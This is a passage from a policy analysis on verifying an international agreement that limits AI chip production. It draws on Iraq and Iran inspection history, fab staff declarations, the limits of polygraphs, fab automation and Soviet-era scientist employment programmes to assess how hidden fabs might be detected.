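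Blix thought that people asked for an Iraqi official, or "minder", to be present because they wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Someone who talks to foreigners alone for three hours can't prove afterwards what they didn't say. A recording would also provide that proof. The IAEA reported in a joint press statement that in March a chemical researcher insisted on a recording and the interview did not go ahead. Since 28 February, four other interviews had fallen through because of conditions set by the witness, and nine had taken place.

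Some people don't want to talk. In a discussion published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a veteran of the Iraq inspections recalled that officials had been eager to produce one man and apologised repeatedly when he refused. When the two finally met, the man was furious throughout, and the inspector was sure his anger was genuine and not an attempt to hide something.

A refusal to be interviewed is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so the people who refused were probably not protecting existing weapons. More witnesses accepted interviews after Iraqi officials began encouraging them to, which suggests that many were doing what they thought their government wanted.

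The private interviews that did happen were long and technical. A senior scientist talked for about four hours, and a missile expert and a chemical engineer for about two and a half hours each, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*. Inspectors also questioned people with minders present. The IAEA did this at one site after the person declined to speak alone, according to its 2003 press statement. Blix told reporters that such interviews were "not useless", as RFE/RL reported, though he did not want witnesses to be intimidated as they had been before.

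None of this shortened the list of unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons, partly because inspectors ran out of time. In February, Iraq named people who had helped destroy its weapons in 1991, including some who had worked on the anthrax, but inspectors had to leave before they could question them. UNMOVIC was also still preparing to ask for interviews abroad when they left. The anthrax witnesses might have helped to show that Iraq was telling the truth. Engineers who had dismantled a fab could do the same for a state accused of still running it.

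In June 2003, Blix warned against the temptation to "jump to the conclusion that something exists just because it is unaccounted for" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). He was talking about weapons, but the same caution applies to an engineer whom inspectors cannot account for.

### Weaker rights in other agreements

The Security Council dictated terms to Iraq after it lost a war. States that negotiate as equals have agreed to much less. Under the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff at a site only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". The state can object that a question is irrelevant, and if the chief inspector insists, the question goes to the state in writing. Inspectors may note any refusal in their confidential report.

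The state can also ask for copies of the information that inspectors gather about the site, so a witness should assume that the government will learn everything they say. The right to interview covers only "facility personnel". Under such a rule, an inspector at a declared fab could question the people working there but would have no clear right to visit an engineer who had left.

The IAEA's authority to interview people is less clear. Its Model Additional Protocol, drawn up in 1997, gives it wider access to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, points out that the protocol doesn't specifically mention interviews with scientists. He thinks they could count as gathering information if the questions stick to uranium and plutonium. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors may interview operators when they visit sites under the protocol. But when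 the IAEA asked Iran for access to individuals in 2005, it presented the request as going beyond Iran's formal obligations.

Iran did not always agree to interviews. The IAEA wanted to question Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior defence ministry scientist, about a physics research centre he had headed. A Security Council resolution of March 2007 put him on a sanctions list and recorded the IAEA's request, "but Iran has refused" (United Nations, *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo*, 2007). The IAEA knew whom it wanted to question and about what, but it could not force Iran to produce him.

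| Rules | Whom inspectors may interview | May the state's officials attend? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1441, Iraq | Anyone relevant, in Iraq or abroad | Only if inspectors agree |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Staff at the inspected site | Yes |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | No specific rule for scientists; operators during visits | No specific rule |
| Draft AI treaty, Scher and colleagues | Past researchers on restricted topics, and people in nearby fields | Yes, the home state may oversee |

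### Proposals for AI agreements

Article IX of the draft treaty proposes possible ways to check its ban on certain AI research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the parties could monitor where those researchers work. The parties could also place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations that seem likely to break the ban.

These rules might already cover some chip engineers, because the draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. An engineer developing a new process could be called for an interview, but one running an old process in a hidden fab might not be. To close that gap, the parties would have to name the specialisms that any advanced fab needs.

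The interviews would not take many people. The invented country from earlier has 3,000 specialists in process integration and lithography. If each interview lasted about three hours, a team could do two a day, or 400 in a year of 200 working days, so eight teams could interview every specialist once a year. Finding interviewers who understand chipmaking and speak the right language might be harder than paying for them.

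Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many claims, including claims about AI chip production. That seems too optimistic when the state oversees the interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks interviews fourth among eight measures against secret AI projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. It proposes also interviewing officials who might know about such a project. It suggests having several employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on, but says this would not stop a highly competent cheat.

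### Could a lie detector help?

Polygraphs and other lie detection come seventh of the eight. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in breathing, pulse and sweating, while a person answers questions. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, citing a 2003 National Research Council report, says scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The paper proposes research into better methods and argues that even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further.

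Because its signal is weak, a polygraph would be more useful for following up a lead than for finding one. Suppose, generously, that it catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 15% of honest people. If 40 of the 3,000 specialists work in a hidden fab and lie about it, testing everyone flags 32 of them and 444 innocent people, so only about one in fifteen of the people flagged is lying. If inspectors instead test only 40 people who left the same departments in one spring, and half of them went to the hidden fab and lie about it, the test flags 16 liars and three innocent people.

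Even a perfect lie detector would not flag an engineer who believes the cover story. A polygraph may also react to an engineer's fear of their own government, which honest engineers would feel too.

### Coached and frightened witnesses

A state can rehearse its witnesses, but inspectors can make this harder by interviewing people separately and asking about small things that real colleagues would remember, such as which machine broke down last month or who took over the night shift. Inventing a workplace for forty people would take a lot of work. It would be easier for the state to use engineers who also work at a declared fab, because nearly everything they said about that fab would be true. Inspectors would then have to concentrate on the days those engineers were away from it.

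Witnesses' fear of reprisal is harder to address. Resolution 1441 allowed families to travel with the witness, but parents, cousins and friends would usually stay behind. China or the United States might also refuse to let its specialists go abroad for questioning. Inspectors could choose people at random and keep every interview the same length, as in Baker and colleagues' whistleblowing scheme. This would hide the source only until inspectors acted on the information. If they turned up at an unknown building two days after speaking to five engineers, the security service would have only five people to question. Waiting a few months would protect the witness better, but the fab could keep making chips while they waited.

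Staff lists could endanger the people named on them. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and an Israeli strike in June 2025 killed Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, who was on the same UN sanctions list. There is no reason to think the list caused either death, since Israel had its own intelligence on Iran's scientists. But according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes and made the safety of its scientists one condition for resuming it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the claim that others had misused the agency's data to enable attacks "an absurd narrative", according to Iran International. Even a false suspicion like this could make states refuse to hand over names.

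### Spying and privacy

A more ordinary worry is that rival companies and spies could use a list of a country's best process engineers to recruit them. Interviews could also expose trade secrets. SMIC would not want American officials asking its engineers about etching recipes, and Intel would not want Chinese officials asking its engineers either. Iraq accused UN inspectors of asking questions for intelligence purposes. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, rejected this but said he might not defend every question they had asked.

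To protect trade secrets, the parties could limit interviews to questions about workplaces, dates, types of machine, trainees and transfers, and leave out machine settings and yields. They could also use interviewers from neutral countries. But a short list of permitted questions is easier to rehearse for, which would make coaching more effective. A reasonable compromise might be to start with the short list and allow technical questions only when answers conflict.

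*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that measures like these could become tools of political repression without safeguards. In China, the government can already find out where its engineers work, so the main change would be that foreigners could too. In the United States, a government register that followed private employees from job to job would be new, and some people would probably refuse to take part. An agreement could at least leave technicians and other easily replaced staff off the list.

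Sealing the list would reduce the remaining risk. Each state would deposit an encrypted copy that it could not alter later. Inspectors would see only job types and sites, pick some entries at random, and have the state reveal those names. They could also ask whether a person they already knew of was on the list, which would expose omissions like Iraq's. But the state would learn from each such question whom the inspectors knew about.

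### What a fab's staff declaration might contain

A declaration should cover the people a hidden fab could not easily do without, including integration and lithography engineers, mask makers and the engineers who install machines. It should include contractors as well as employees, because a state could otherwise keep specialists off the list by moving them to a staffing agency.

| Entry | How inspectors could check it | What a mismatch might mean |
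|---|---|---|
| Specialism and experience, by process generation | Patents, university records, former employers | The state left out a specialist or misdescribed the job |
| Current site and start date | Door records and interviews on site | The person really works elsewhere |
| Days spent at other sites | Pay and travel records, colleagues' accounts | A hidden fab shares the engineer |
| Transfers and departures, with the new employer | The new employer's records, a meeting with the person | The new job is a cover |
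| Trainees from outside the fab, and who sent them | The sender's staff list | Another site is preparing to open |

Fabs might update these entries every three months and report departures within a few weeks. When someone could not be found, inspectors would first ask the state for an explanation, then talk to former colleagues and ask to see the person. One missing engineer might be ill, in prison or unwilling to meet foreigners. Even if forty engineers from the same two departments were missing, inspectors would still not know which building to visit. To find it, they would need a former colleague who remembered the name of a town, or a delivery record or satellite image that pointed to the site.

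## Will automation remove the people who might talk?

For some years, automation probably won't remove the people who might talk. Machines in advanced fabs already move and process wafers with little human help, yet TSMC had more employees per wafer of capacity in 2025 than in 2018. People still repair the machines and develop the process, and many more build and supply the fab. The bigger long-term worry is that AI could replace the know-how of scarce process engineers, because a state could then run a secret fab with a few dozen trusted people.

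### What already runs without people

In an advanced fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine. TSMC has connected several of its fabs this way, according to the *intelligent operations* page on its website. A similar link could supply a hidden hall beside a declared fab without using a driver who might talk, although inspectors could follow the rails.

Dispatching software decides which box goes to which machine next, and other software adjusts the machines. For example, suppose a machine should deposit a film 50 nanometres thick, but the last film came out at 52 nanometres after 100 seconds. The software calculates a rate of 0.52 nanometres a second, so 96 seconds should be right for the next wafer. It might choose 98 seconds, because part of the error could come from the measurement. Fabs can't measure every wafer after every step, so TSMC also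 uses "virtual metrology", which estimates the result from the machine's own sensor readings.

### What people still do

Samsung's fabs still need people to maintain equipment, supply parts and look after the building's systems, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. An etching machine, for example, collects residue, and its inner parts wear out. Technicians have to open it, replace the parts, clean and reseal it, and run test wafers before production can restart.

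Handling faults takes more judgement. If a machine stops halfway through a step, someone has to decide whether the wafers inside can be saved. Process integration engineers look for the causes of defects that may have started dozens of steps earlier. Engineers also have to install new machines and match their results to those of the machines already running.

### Staff per wafer has not fallen

If automation were replacing fab workers, chipmakers should need fewer people for the same capacity. The table compares TSMC's workforce and capacity in 2018 with the figures in its 2025 annual report. Capacity is measured in 300-millimetre-equivalent wafers.

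| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 48,752 | 90,557 |
| Yearly capacity, in wafers | Over 12 million | Over 17 million |
| Employees per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity | 49 | 64 |
| Professionals per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity | 22 | 32 |
| Technicians per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity | 17 | 18 |

Changes in how full the fabs were don't explain the rise. Employees per thousand wafers shipped a month rose from 54 in 2018 to 72 in 2025. TSMC shipped 10.8 million wafers in 2018, according to its *2018 Business Overview*, and 15 million in 2025, according to the company.

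However, technicians fell from 35% of TSMC's staff in 2018 to 33% in 2019 (by figures in the Taipei Times) and 28% in 2025. About 60% of the growth in staff per wafer came from professionals, mostly engineers, who could tell an inspector more than technicians could. Another quarter came from assistant engineers and clerks.

These figures probably understate what automation has achieved, because newer processes have more steps. If the average wafer now goes through 50% more steps, each technician handles nearly 50% more steps too. Commercial chipmakers use these gains to make more complicated chips, but a hidden fab could stick to one older process and cut staff instead.

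SMIC had 19,952 employees at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar, and a monthly capacity of 1.059 million eight-inch wafers, according to TrendForce. That capacity equals about 471,000 twelve-inch wafers, so SMIC had 42 employees per thousand twelve-inch wafers of monthly capacity, a third fewer than TSMC. The most likely reason is that SMIC mostly makes older chips, not that its fabs are more automated.

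### Samsung's plan for unmanned fabs

Samsung has the most ambitious reported goal. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* relays Asian press reports that the company wants its fabs to run entirely without human labour by that year. Samsung's own announcement is more modest, and people could still work in the plants it describes. According to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030*, the company will turn all its plants into "AI-driven autonomous factories" by 2030, using AI throughout production, with AI agents for quality and logistics and detailed factory simulations called "digital twins".

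Robots are further behind. ETNews reported in November 2026 that Samsung's chip division had set up a robotics team, which planned to choose partner companies by the end of the year, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. Routine maintenance will probably come first, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). Two years seems very short to get from the first robots to a fab with no people, especially as unexpected repairs are harder than routine ones.

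Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on how mobile fab robots should recharge, as Lillian Chen (2026) writes in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. Rivals rarely cooperate like this, so they probably expect to buy many robots. But unmanned fabs are not close, because the industry is still working out basics such as how the robots will recharge.

AI software is spreading faster than robots. TSMC uses generative AI to help engineers find why a process has drifted. Park (박, 2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*, reports that SK Hynix has built a model that predicts the shape an etching step will leave, so engineers can try settings on a computer and make fewer test wafers. In 2025 Nvidia announced that Samsung would use more than 50,000 of its processors for chipmaking, including to predict when machines will need maintenance. Nvidia sells the processors,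 so its promises about the results deserve some caution. No published figures show how many jobs any of these projects replaced.

### How many people would still know

The small hidden line estimated earlier would have 330 staff. The other figures in the table are guesses, and the number of builders is from the middle of the earlier range.

| People who know of the site | Staffed as now | Half the staff | A tenth of the staff |
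|---|---|---|---|
| Operating staff | 330 | 165 | 33 |
| Builders | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Installers and visiting equipment engineers | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Suppliers, mask makers and officials | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,180 | 1,015 | 883 |

Cutting the staff by 90% reduces the total by only a quarter. If the state fitted out an existing building with just 200 builders, the total would fall 38%, from 780 to 483. Full-size fabs depend even more on builders. According to Lee (이, 2026), in *SK하이닉스 용인 팹 속 '트리니티팹'*, about 20,000 people a day are working on SK Hynix's huge new memory fab in Yongin, South Korea. Using robots in the finished cleanroom won't reduce the number of people needed to build it.

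But these totals count everyone equally, and most builders could report only that they had worked on a cleanroom. They also leave when construction ends. After that, only the operating staff and a few regular visitors could say what the fab was making or how much.

The effect of automation on secrecy therefore depends heavily on which staff go first. A state could halve the workforce by removing 165 of the 200 technicians and operators while keeping all 130 engineers. The site would be quieter, but almost as many people could still describe the process.

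Getting down to 33 people would be much harder. On the shift pattern used earlier, staffing four posts day and night would take 16 of them. The other 17 would have to do all the engineering, which 130 people do now. AI would have to do most of the engineers' work, since robots alone wouldn't be enough.

If automation could reduce the staff from 130 engineers to 33 people, the chance that at least one of them became a foreign source within five years would fall from 34% to about 10%, assuming the rate of spying at Los Alamos. The state could lower the risk further by picking the 33 most loyal people and guarding them closely. But compartmentation would suffer, because each person would have to understand a large part of the fab, and a single defector could reveal nearly everything.

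### Could AI replace the scarce engineers?

An AI system with the expertise to run an advanced process would shrink the workforce and spare a state without experienced engineers from having to recruit them from TSMC or Samsung. The lawsuits and spy inquiries that exposed earlier recruitment might then never start. Counting the specialists missing from their usual jobs would no longer help reveal a secret fab either, because none would be missing.

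Chipmakers have already written down much of what such a system would need to learn. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and its machines record far more data than anyone could read. A state with one working fab could train a model on that fab's records, then use the model to run a second fab in secret.

Early versions of such tools exist. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a "virtual process engineer" for one part of lithography. Light blurs small patterns, so software changes the shapes on the mask to compensate, following a recipe that engineers write for each process generation and layer. In *VPEvolve*, a language model reads process manuals and examines where the errors are. It then edits the recipe, tests it with a commercial correction program and uses the result to choose its next edit. This skilled work is one of the easier engineering jobs to hand to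 AI because it can be done almost entirely on a computer.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) went a step further by letting an AI agent write recipes for a real machine that deposits thin films. The agent worked from a target design and calibration data from the laboratory's archive. But a person still entered every measurement used to score the results, and the study lists sixteen ways the link between agent and machine went wrong. The study also covered only one type of machine, whereas a fab has to make hundreds of steps work together.

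AI may also take over fault-finding. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small automated factory in which each module had its own language-model agent. The agents diagnosed faults that nobody had programmed them to handle. However, the factory did not make chips, and diagnosing a fault is different from opening a machine to fix it.

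The main reply to this worry is that know-how has to be tested on real wafers. A wafer takes roughly two to three months to pass through an advanced fab, so a team gets only about four to six complete rounds of learning a year, however fast its AI is. The team can run many experiments at once and test short groups of steps separately, but somebody still has to supply the wafers and keep the machines working. Kim Jung-hwan, a team leader at SK Hynix, told a conference in November 2026 that new equipment and materials arrive with each year's products, so a model stays accurate for a much shorter time than in other industries. There is also little experimental data during development.

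This reply is fairly strong for a state developing a new process and much weaker for one copying an old process. A copied process doesn't need new materials every year, and its data already exist. The state would still need technicians to maintain the machines, but technicians are easier to train and replace than integration engineers.

AI could also let experts help a site without going there. TSMC is already introducing wearable devices that let employees in different places work together. A technician at a hidden fab could wear a camera while an engineer at a declared fab explained a repair. The engineer would not need to know where the technician was, and might believe the machine was in another declared fab.

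### Automated fabs leave more records

Automation replaces some human witnesses with data. Chipmaking machines around the world use a common standard to report alarms, settings and changes in their condition, according to *SemiFA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write reports on failed chips. One engineer with access to those records could copy a fab's whole production history, which hundreds of technicians could not have pieced together from memory. A foreign intelligence service might also steal the records without recruiting anybody.

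Automated fabs also tend to share data with more outsiders. In June 2026 Samsung had a platform that shared live process data with makers of equipment and parts, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews, which relayed a South Korean report. Samsung sees this as a step towards unmanned fabs, because the equipment makers can help train AI to run them. Staff at those companies could tell from such data that a fab existed, and possibly which process it used.

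A hidden fab would stay offline. Its operators would lose some of the suppliers' help and would have to bring in software updates and replacement robots by hand or through a declared site. An offline machine would not look very suspicious, because chipmakers already guard their data closely. Records are therefore likely to be more useful for catching secret production inside a declared fab, where inspectors could demand to see them.

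### Signs that too few people are left

Declared fabs could provide an early warning. The most useful sign would be a new advanced fab reaching normal yields without bringing in experienced staff. TSMC's recent fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto took between a third and a half of their staff from existing fabs. If that share fell below about 5% at a fab making AI chips, AI or better documents would probably have replaced much of the tacit knowledge that makes engineers scarce.

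Inspectors should also watch staffing at fabs that keep running the same process, because switching to a new process can hide automation's effect on staffing. TSMC's plans for Arizona imply 67 employees per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. If a fab of that generation could operate with fewer than seven, that would show a nine-tenths cut is possible. The count would have to include contractors and remote staff, or a company could appear to automate jobs that it had only moved elsewhere.

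A third sign would be robots that can fix unexpected breakdowns on machines from every major maker. A fab would need a resident repair crew until then, though robots that change parts on schedule would replace some technicians. An agreement could require declared fabs to report how many hours people spend in the cleanroom and how many breakdowns people had to fix.

The parties could also test the danger by having a few dozen people run a small line in a declared fab for a year with the best available AI and robots. If they achieved a useful yield, inspectors could no longer expect a secret fab to have enough staff for someone to talk.

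## Does employing displaced specialists keep them out of secret programmes?

If an agreement closed or limited fabs, some skilled people would lose their jobs, and a secret programme could hire them. Western governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and paid tens of thousands of its scientists to do civilian research. The grants probably made those scientists less willing to work for states such as Iran or North Korea, but the grants did much less to stop Russia from using its own experts. This is a serious limitation for chips, because a state such as China could staff a hidden fab from its own industry.

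### The science centre in Moscow

The Soviet Union left behind between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, and state funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Some of the scientists were desperate. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, the former director of a biological weapons institute, offered to sell his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to his memoir as recounted in Issues in Science and Technology.

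That November the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in Moscow in March 1994. Its first director recalls that the centre operated on a temporary basis for 18 years because Russia's parliament was not ready to ratify the agreement (Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*).

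Teams of scientists proposed civilian projects, such as cancer drugs or ways to clean up pollution. Their own government had to approve each proposal before the donors could choose it. The United States generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team, and it rejected projects with military uses. It refused to fund a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The centre paid scientists directly into their bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

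By the end of 2017, over 76,000 scientists had received $569.4 million in grants, an average of about $7,500 each, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. Many had never been weapons specialists, since Schweitzer puts the number of former weapons scientists who took part at just over 30,000.

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre, and gave formal notice in July 2011. Its officials said the centre had done its job and Russia no longer needed foreign programmes reaching into its national security establishment. Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that nobody in the Russian government wanted to take responsibility for the centre. Russia's withdrawal took effect in July 2015, and the centre moved its head office to Astana, Kazakhstan. It paid grants to only 1,129 scientists in 2016.

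### Ukraine, Iraq and Libya

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States founded a similar centre in Kyiv in 1993. It has put over $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press's *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave it, though the EU remains a donor. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list the ISTC.

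The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme for former Soviet scientists and later extended it to Iraq and Libya. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million on Iraq and approved 29 projects there, including one on wheat that tolerates salty soil. The projects were short because of the fighting, and most had no commercial future. In Libya, officials estimated that about 200 scientists had dangerous knowledge. The Libyan government kept paying them, so the Americans concentrated on converting weapons facilities to other work, such as removing salt from seawater. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), only about $24,000 of the $934,000 spent on Libya was spent in the country, and the rest went to American national laboratories.

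### What Russian scientists said they would do

The main evidence that grants work comes from Ball and Gerber's survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers from a Russian polling firm questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes. About 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those without. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing than the others.

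Half of the sample had Western grants, so each group had about 300 people. With groups that size, the difference of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about six points, before allowing for how the researchers weighted the answers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But grant winners may have been better scientists with more to lose by leaving. Ball and Gerber's finding that Russian grants made no such difference counts against this explanation, since those grants were competitive too. Russian grants also tended to be small, so the size of the payment may have mattered more than the contact with the West.

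A fairer test would compare grant winners with rejected applicants, who made up 12% of respondents. The 25% figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied.

The survey also missed some of the people who mattered most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that interviewers had to replace 130 scientists on the original list who were working abroad or somewhere distant. Most of these scientists had probably taken ordinary jobs, but nobody asked them. In 2004 the researchers reached 600 more scientists at closed biological institutes, but had to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers. They left those answers out of their 2008 analysis because the scientists might not have felt free to speak.

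Specialists who say they would consider a job also won't necessarily take it. According to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of those who left were probably never a danger, with or without a grant. A grant doesn't stop someone from teaching, either. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that foreigners were increasingly learning weapons skills at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed one such course for Iranian students in St Petersburg.

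### What the auditors found

In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the Moscow and Kyiv centres. Three-quarters of them spent 100 days or less on those projects that year, and nearly half spent 50 days or less. GAO pointed out that the contracts did not forbid them to spend the rest of the year working on Russian nuclear weapons.

Part-time grants could still have kept people in Russia, since fifty days' pay came to about $1,050, roughly what the average Russian earned in a year. But the grants didn't necessarily take them away from weapons work. Another American programme, for Russia's closed nuclear cities, employed about 370 people by the end of 2000. Most of the scientists it paid were still working on Russia's weapons programme, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001).

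The Department of Energy's programme often paid people it was not meant for. GAO checked the records of 97 projects and found that 54% of the 6,453 participants had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some may have hidden it, since American laboratory officials said that Russian law prohibited asking. But 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff, so a programme meant to move weapons scientists into civilian work may have helped their institutes replace them.

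The department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but nearly a third were part-time. One institute that had supposedly gained 350 jobs could account for at most 160. Only 37% of the $63.5 million the programme spent up to June 1998 went to institutes in Russia and its neighbours, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999).

These audits don't contradict the survey, because Ball and Gerber asked whether scientists would work for another country, while the auditors looked at what the scientists were doing at home. A chip scheme modelled on the ISTC might similarly discourage Taiwanese engineers from joining a secret fab abroad. It would do little to stop China from moving engineers from SMIC to a hidden site, since China would have to approve the scheme and could keep its most useful people out of it. Russia's defence ministry did much the same with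 four biological institutes, which never sent the ISTC a proposal.

### Who would lose work in the chip industry

The number of displaced engineers would depend mainly on whether fabs could switch to other products. The table compares a full halt to advanced chipmaking with the strictest kind of cap, which bans new AI chips but lets fabs make everything else.

The estimate for the full halt assumes that a quarter of TSMC's capacity, or about 355,000 wafers a month, runs advanced processes. The estimate for the AI-only ban assumes that the world makes 20 million large AI processors a year, about the number of AI chips Epoch AI counted in existence. If 40 of the 60 processors on each wafer work, making them takes about 42,000 wafers a month. Both estimates use the earlier range of 67 to 100 workers per thousand wafers for TSMC's Arizona fabs and the American figure of 39% for engineers and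 scientists.

| | Full halt to advanced chipmaking (TSMC only) | Ban on AI chips only (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers lost each month | 355,000 | 42,000 |
| Fab jobs at risk | 24,000 to 36,000 | 2,800 to 4,200 |
| Engineers and scientists among them | 9,000 to 14,000 | 1,100 to 1,600 |

These figures are rough. A full halt would also affect Samsung, Intel and SMIC, and either measure would affect makers of memory, packaging and equipment. Some recent AI chips contain two large processors, which would double the wafers they need. A looser cap would put fewer jobs at risk. Even under a complete ban on AI chips, a fab could use many of the same machines to make phone or computer processors, so most of its engineers might keep their jobs if customers wanted those chips. Companies would probably cut expansion first, which would hurt builders and new graduates more than experienced engineers.

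Chip engineers also have much better job prospects than Russian weapons scientists had in 1992. TSMC is still hiring, and foreign companies have long competed for its engineers. Under a cap, an employment scheme might only need to help people move between companies or retrain. After a full halt, however, thousands of engineers would lose their jobs at once, and the companies that would normally hire them would be closing fabs too.

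At an assumed $100,000 a year each, replacing the pay of 1,600 displaced engineers would cost $160 million a year. For 14,000 engineers, it would cost $1.4 billion a year, more than twice what the ISTC paid in grants between 1994 and 2017. A secret programme could still offer more, as CXMT allegedly did to recruit from Samsung.

### Could a scheme stop a hidden fab from hiring?

A small hidden line would need about 130 engineers. Suppose that 1,600 engineers lost their jobs and that the Russian survey's percentages applied to them, which is a big assumption. Without support, 25%, or 400 people, might consider an offer from a secret fab. With support, about 190 might, which is still enough to staff the line.

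But recruiting them would be riskier. If 25% of engineers were willing and recruiters could not tell which ones, they would have to approach about 520 people to find 130, and 390 would refuse. If support cut the willing share to 12%, they would have to approach about 1,080, and 950 would refuse. Support would therefore more than double the number of people who could report an offer, even though enough willing engineers remained. This matters more for chips than for nuclear weapons, where one or two experts could do great harm by themselves.

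The scheme would also have to avoid maintaining the skills a secret fab needs. Engineers would probably prefer chipmaking research to unrelated work, but a project on better etching or lithography could help a hidden fab, just as the satellite rocket could have helped a missile programme. Jobs making power chips or sensors on older processes would be safer, though they would still preserve some useful know-how. Paying people to leave the industry would let their skills fade, but some of the best might refuse. Since a halt would stop the technology from advancing, engineers' skills could also stay useful to a secret fab for longer than in a fast-moving industry.

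### Keeping in touch with the specialists

A job also lets inspectors regularly check where someone is. ISTC staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence, and compared their timesheets with financial reports. They also had informal contact with project teams about once a week. American payments to former biological weapons scientists improved access to some of the civilian facilities where they had worked, according to State Department testimony in *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

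When someone spent 50 days on a project, the centre did not monitor them for the other 170 days of its standard working year. Auditors also had to give institutes 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and could not look at records of the scientists' other work. A chip scheme would be more useful for inspectors if it offered full-time jobs and reported unexplained absences quickly.

An employment scheme would give displaced engineers a reason to stay in touch, which would make it easier to monitor where they work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes this kind of monitoring for certain AI researchers. The scheme could also help keep staff declarations up to date, since an engineer who left a declared fab would have a known new employer instead of disappearing from the list.

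The host state might see such a scheme as spying. In 2022 Russia accused the Kyiv centre of funding biological weapons research for the Pentagon, which the centre and Western governments denied. China would have similar suspicions if the United States paid SMIC's former engineers and sent inspectors to interview them. It might accept a scheme in which each country paid its own engineers and inspectors from both sides checked attendance. But a government that wanted to cheat could then put its hidden fab's staff on the payroll and falsify their timesheets.
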